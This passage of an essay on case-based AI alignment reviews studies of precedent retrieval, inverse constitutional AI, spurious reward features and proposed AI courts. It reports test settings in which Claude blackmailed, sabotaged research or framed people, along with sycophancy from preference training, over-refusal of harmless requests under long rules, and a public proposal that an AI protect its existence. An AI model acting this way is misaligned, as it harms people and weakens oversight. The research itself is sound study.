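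Each past decision in the Facebook test named the category that the post had violated, which is closer to a reason than "remove". Mazzoni and Failla checked whether this helped by replacing the names with arbitrary codes. With past decisions but no written rules, Jev scored 52.5 per cent with the codes and 50.9 per cent with the names. Readable names did not help, and Jev seems to have worked mostly by matching similar posts.

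*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the outcome of a past case from its facts. In one example, a customer asks the game store Steam for a refund after an update removed the multiplayer mode advertised on the store page. The customer bought the game nine days ago and has played for three hours, an hour over the limit for an automatic refund, so the store can choose whether to grant one.

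The team showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three near-copies of this request, each with one feature that counted heavily against a refund, such as a ban from the game. When all three were recorded as "deny", the model refused the new request in all six attempts. When the team changed the recorded outcomes to "approve" without changing the facts, the model granted the refund in all six.

They repeated this with 65 borderline requests under paraphrased policies from nine real companies and agencies. Each request had three near-copies that the policy would approve and three that it would deny. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request, in per cent. Without past cases, it approved 55.1 per cent.

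| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Past cases whose facts support approval | Past cases whose facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None shown | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| Denied | 5.6 | 28.7 |

A lawyer would expect part of this pattern. If a store's past cases include an approval of a weaker request, there is even more reason to approve the new one, and the approval rate is highest then. If they include a denial of a stronger request, the new one should also be denied, and the approval rate is lowest. The reason model follows the same logic, although Yao and colleagues do not use that model.

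The results for correctly recorded cases are harder to defend. If a store refuses a refund because the player was banned, that decision does not settle the request of a player who was not banned. A court would distinguish the earlier case. DeepSeek's approval rate fell from 55.1 per cent to 28.7 per cent when the prompt included correctly denied cases, and to 44.1 per cent when it included correctly approved ones. Some of this drop may come from adding a database search to the prompt, but the precedents also seem to have affected the answer when they should have left the question open.

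When the records gave no outcomes, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that the request may look weaker by comparison, as when a customer who played for three hours appears beside three who played for less than two. This resembles distinguishing, but the gap in approval rates was about as large for requests that human reviewers would have approved as for those they would have denied. The model may therefore have been distinguishing cases on differences that did not matter.

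Recorded outcomes also moved GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, by about 31 to 33 points. For DeepSeek, the effect fell from 42.7 points to 9.0 when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Most case repositories will contain few near-copies of a new query, so the effect may usually be weaker in practice. A repository full of model-written variants could be an exception.

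CLG treats every past decision as reliable, in the spirit of *stare decisis*. When Yao and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the stored outcomes, DeepSeek's decisions shifted by about 16 points towards the false records. The team then had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts. The four versions of this check reduced the shift by an estimated 31 to 50 per cent, short of the team's 70 per cent target. The results were also consistent with no reduction. The remaining shift came from the checking model's own errors.

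### Training on cases

Developers can also use cases in training, so that a model does not need to look them up. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. The paper compares long, detailed rules covering twelve categories of harm with short rules plus illustrative cases. The short rules include general instructions, such as respecting social norms and the law.

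They first put this material in the prompt, without any training. On a standard set of harmful requests, Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, complied with 6.22 per cent with no added instructions, 1.61 per cent with the long rules, and 0.32 per cent with short rules and cases. For LLaMA-3-8B the figures were 0.64, 2.56 and 0.32 per cent, so the long rules made it slightly less safe. These rates are low, and the difference between 0.64 and 0.32 per cent is about one request in 300.

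The long rules also made all the models less helpful with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. Jin and colleagues think long lists lead a model to look for forbidden words and overlook unlisted harms.

They then trained the two small models on 500 examples of reasoning written with either long rules or short rules and cases. After training with short rules and cases, both models complied with 0.28 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 1.79 per cent (LLaMA) and 2.88 per cent (Deepthought) after training with long rules. Both kinds of training made the models somewhat less helpful with harmless requests, but the drop was smaller with short rules and cases.

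To avoid this loss, Jin and colleagues developed case-augmented deliberative alignment, which uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good responses. LLaMA originally answered 88.0 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with 85.2 per cent after ordinary training with cases and 89.1 per cent with the new method. For Deepthought, the corresponding figures were 88.8, 86.6 and 91.2 per cent.

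These results do not isolate the effect of the cases, because the two kinds of material also differ in the length of their rules. Jin and colleagues did not test short rules alone, which might have done just as well. Mazzoni and Failla's comparison is better evidence because they kept the rules the same and added only the cases.

The reinforcement learning rewards the model for stating reasons. Every training request is harmful, and the model loses a point for complying, scores zero for refusing without an explanation, and gains a point for refusing with one. Jin and colleagues did not score whether the explanation was correct, because they found that explanations were generally sound when the refusal was right. A model can therefore gain the point for a correct refusal with a bad reason, and the error may go unnoticed until the same reason leads the model to refuse a harmless request.

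## Drawing general rules from judged cases

A model can also reach right answers for a bad reason when its training data contain no reasons. Suppose reviewers compare ten pairs of answers to factual questions, and in every pair prefer the answer that is both longer and better sourced. "Prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the better-sourced answer" each explain all ten choices. The reviewers probably cared about the sources, which would make the length incidental, but nothing in the data shows this.

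An eleventh pair can separate the rules "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the better-sourced answer" if its better-sourced answer is the shorter one. If the reviewers choose that answer, "prefer the longer answer" fails as a general rule. Ten thousand more pairs like the first ten would not separate the rules, because in those pairs the better-sourced answer is also the longer one.

To see why, suppose a model gives one weight to length and another to sourcing, then turns the total into a probability with the standard logistic function. The probability depends only on the sum of the weights in the first ten pairs, where the preferred answer has both advantages, but on their difference in the eleventh, where each answer has one.

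| Weight on length | Weight on sourcing | Chance of agreeing with the reviewers on each of the ten pairs | Chance of choosing the short, well-sourced answer in the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |

If both weights start at zero, training on the ten pairs raises them equally, as in the middle row. The model then matches the reviewers' judgments on all ten pairs but favors neither option in the eleventh.

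### What models pick up from real feedback

Real feedback is less tidy but has the same problem. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) call features such as length "spurious" when they predict people's choices but aren't the reason for them. A model can learn to rely on such a feature because preferred answers tend to have it, or because it often occurs with a feature that does matter. Both causes lie in how the examples were chosen, so collecting more examples in the same way won't remove them.

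The evidence that models treat a dictum as the ratio is strongest for response length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) brings together earlier findings that longer responses are over-represented among preferred ones, and that training on human feedback greatly amplifies even a slight tendency of this kind.

Flattery is a more disputed example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how it could arise. If people reward answers that accept their premises, a model trained to predict their choices can learn that "agreement is good", and further training strengthens the habit. However, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured flattery after each stage of training in three open model families, using three tests. Before preference training, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference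 training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) likewise finds that preferred responses are only somewhat more validating on average, and that the gap is often largest where agreement is appropriate. So preference feedback probably explains only part of the flattery. Much of the rest was already present after models were trained to imitate example responses, and imitation can also pass on incidental features.

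### Who decides which likenesses count

Caputo makes a more general criticism of case-based alignment. Following Sunstein, he points out that any two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways. Someone has to decide which similarities matter, and in existing case repositories experts do. If they name the user's age as relevant, variants of a case with different ages may show that adulthood makes a difference. But if they list sourcing and overlook length, nobody writes the variants that would show whether length matters.

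Caputo's first remedy is to involve the public. People would deliberate about principles, then judge examples of a model applying them, and could explain their judgments. They would also discuss which similarities between cases should matter. His second remedy is to combine principles with cases by adding decisions from many contexts and cultures to a constitution. Cases in which two principles conflict would show which one people consider more important.

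The second remedy has some experimental support. In Mazzoni and Failla's moderation tests, adding past decisions to written rules helped one of the two models a great deal.

Public deliberation has a weaker record. About 1,000 Americans took part in Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written constitution. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found that some proposals were contradictory and others were harmful or not serious, such as "The AI must protect its existence at all costs". The developers filtered out many of these, but vague principles remained, including one to choose the "most acceptable" response. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) also cites the experiment as evidence that the public struggles to write usable guidelines when it tries to agree on broad principles from scratch.

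Caputo's version avoids some of this because people would judge concrete applications. But the language model that writes the applications would choose which features to vary, so it would take over part of the experts' role, and its choices would be harder to see.

### Proposing candidate rules

Another approach is to infer the rules from decisions people have already made. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a method for doing this with preference feedback. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, starts with principles and uses them to produce judgements. Their method (ICAI) works in the opposite direction:

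1. A language model looks at a pair of answers and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each principle to all the pairs, recording which answer it favours or that it does not apply.
5. The program discards principles that do not help to predict the choices, or that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the best.

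Researchers check the resulting constitution by having a model use it to predict people's choices. Findeis and colleagues drew principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the human choices, so they also reversed every choice to see whether the method could recover preferences that the model did not share. GPT-4o matched 27 per cent of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66 per cent with one. When they skipped the last two steps and picked principles at random, GPT-4o matched only 41 per cent, so most of the improvement came from testing the principles.

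In *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases*, Blass (2023) built a system that compares real Illinois tort cases, finds the structure they share and turns it into logical rules for new cases. The system could outperform standard machine-learning methods, and a person can inspect its rules.

ICAI does not solve the ten-pair problem, because both rules would get a perfect score. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can fit people's choices without having guided them. On the unreversed choices, three of their six runs produced principles favouring wordy or redundant answers. They suggest using such results to find biases in the data, which seems safer than adopting the principles as rules.

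*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, ICAI+, that uses counterexamples to improve mediocre principles. The model is given cases where a principle succeeded and cases where it failed, and is asked for a better wording. Courts do something similar when they narrow a rule after meeting a case it handles badly. Average accuracy on unseen pairs rose only from 64.5 to 65.5 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

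### Testing the candidates

Testing a rule on held-out cases, which played no part in proposing it, shows whether it works beyond the examples it was drawn from. But if the held-out cases come from the same source as those examples, they usually share the same coincidences. For example, if judges prefer better-sourced answers and those answers are nearly always longer, the rule "prefer the longer answer" will also pass the test.

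Contrast cases separate features that usually occur together, as the eleventh pair does. Case variants that change one dimension at a time can do the same. Moya and colleagues use a related device in training, which they call a tie. They change only an incidental feature of a preferred answer, such as its length, then present the two versions as equally good, with each equally likely to count as the winner. In the calculation above, any weight on length would worsen the model's predictions about such a pair, so training pushes that weight towards zero.

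A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two versions. Moya and colleagues therefore choose the ties on which the model's preference is strongest. This reduces reliance on spurious features about as much as choosing ties at random, but with fewer ties.

However, whoever creates a tie must already know that the feature is incidental. Length sometimes matters, for example when a user needs a full explanation. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of two methods for reducing a model's reliance on length. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. It also warns that correcting one bias can shift a model's reliance to another. It is safer to show reviewers both versions and ask which they prefer. If they have no preference, length was incidental, at least for that kind of question.

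### Do different interpreters apply the rule alike?

A rule that passes these tests may still mean different things to different readers. He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from an earlier Claude constitution and asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied with them. Using conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, they applied all the rules to 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules to 5,000.

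For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a few, including a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent. Disagreement usually fell when He and colleagues told the models how to interpret the rules, using twelve strategies adapted from those courts apply to statutes. Some strategies worked only for certain rules.

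He et al. also had a model rewrite five disputed rules. They measured disagreement among twelve simulated interpreters (one model using each of the twelve strategies) on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 1 (an even split). One rule said that a response must "respect everyone's privacy" and several other rights. Disagreement over it fell from 0.345 to 0.096 when the model reworded it to "must not infringe upon anyone's privacy".

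The new wording is easier to apply, because a bread recipe clearly infringes nobody's privacy, but it is hard to say whether it "respects" privacy. The new rule is arguably also less demanding, since an assistant that notices a stranger's address in a user's photo and says nothing has not infringed anything. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in the revisions He and colleagues selected, but the team warns that consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. For example, "Prefer the longer answer" would score very well on a consistency test because anyone can count words, while "Prefer the better-sourced answer" would score worse even if it is the right rule.

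Another difficulty is that lists of rules rarely specify which rule prevails in a conflict. Clifford and colleagues applied the same ICAI principles in two ways, either by having a language model read the whole list and decide, or by counting each principle as one vote and following the majority. The two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of pairs, or 78 per cent with ICAI+. Different models applying a single principle chose the same answer about 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent when one model was asked twice, so a constitution's effect depends partly on the model that interprets it.

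### Recording how far the rule reaches

All ten pairs concerned factual questions. If a user later asks for help with a letter of condolence, "prefer the better-sourced answer" should not apply, but a model that has only the rule has no basis for excluding that request. The record should therefore include the kinds of request the rule was drawn from, the contrast cases that tested it, and any opposing considerations the reviewers weighed. A later decision-maker can then distinguish the new case by identifying something the reviewers did not consider.

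The record should also include whose judgements the rule came from. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of preferring the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information". Where it applied, it matched 58 per cent of choices in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, but only 41 per cent in Chatbot Arena, where people bring their own questions. A rule drawn from PRISM would therefore often be wrong in Chatbot Arena.

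ICAI records how often each principle applies and how often it matches people's choices when it does. In the AlpacaEval collection, a preference for numbered lists was relevant to only 12 per cent of pairs and matched the choice in 73 per cent of those. These percentages are useful but do not explain why people sometimes preferred the answer without a list.

### Asking the decider for the reason

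Much of this work would be unnecessary if the people who decided a case also explained why. Darmon and Reed propose that AI companies set up internal courts that would decide cases and give their reasons. Users would flag responses that seemed to break a model's constitution, and an AI system would pick out those that raised new and widely relevant questions. A court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff would choose which of these cases to hear, invite written arguments from the public and publish a reasoned opinion. The company would train its next model on the opinions, and current models could consult them.

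Darmon and Reed contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on the company's platforms. Its rulings apply to other posts only if they contain "identical content with parallel context", in effect the narrowest possible ratio. The board issued fewer than 250 rulings in five years, so it had little influence over the billions of moderation decisions made each day. Darmon and Reed expect an AI court's rulings to apply much more widely, because a model can generalise from a few well-reasoned examples.

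They cite research by Meta and Anthropic for this, without naming the studies. The Anthropic study is probably Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), *Teaching Claude Why*. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where the model could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with added instructions, such as to think carefully about ethics and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant in these responses still behaved well, but was more likely to explain its ethical reasoning. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per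 cent.

In another set of examples, the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these examples achieved the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. The model trained on the smaller set also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

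These results support training on reasons as well as outcomes, but they are only indirect evidence for AI courts. Claude wrote the explanations, and the tests involved clear misconduct, whereas a court would mostly hear cases where the right answer was disputed. The better examples may also have differed from the others in ways besides their reasons.

A stated reason may also not be the one that decided the case. In *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, Anthropic had 50 professional analysts do a statistical analysis with an AI agent. Each key decision had two defensible options, and the researchers randomly assigned which one the agent would favour. The analysts mostly followed the agent, but few mentioned it when giving their reasons. In Darmon and Reed's proposal, a model would sort and preselect cases, and the court's human staff would make the final choice. The preselection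 could similarly influence the staff without their opinions showing it.

In law, a judge's stated reason can bind later courts even if the judge had other motives. But if decisions keep depending on an unstated factor, the published reason will predict them badly. A company could check for this with contrast cases that change the suspected factor, to see whether the court's decision changes.

Training on whole opinions creates a different problem, because the model learns from the dicta as well as the ratio. Kutasov and colleagues found that training text can affect behaviour well beyond its subject. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A careless aside in an opinion, like the remark about teenagers in the grapefruit case,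 might have a similarly broad but unwelcome effect. Darmon and Reed do not propose separating the holding from the rest of an opinion before training. A court could do so by writing the holding as a separate text, and could label it for models that look up the opinion.
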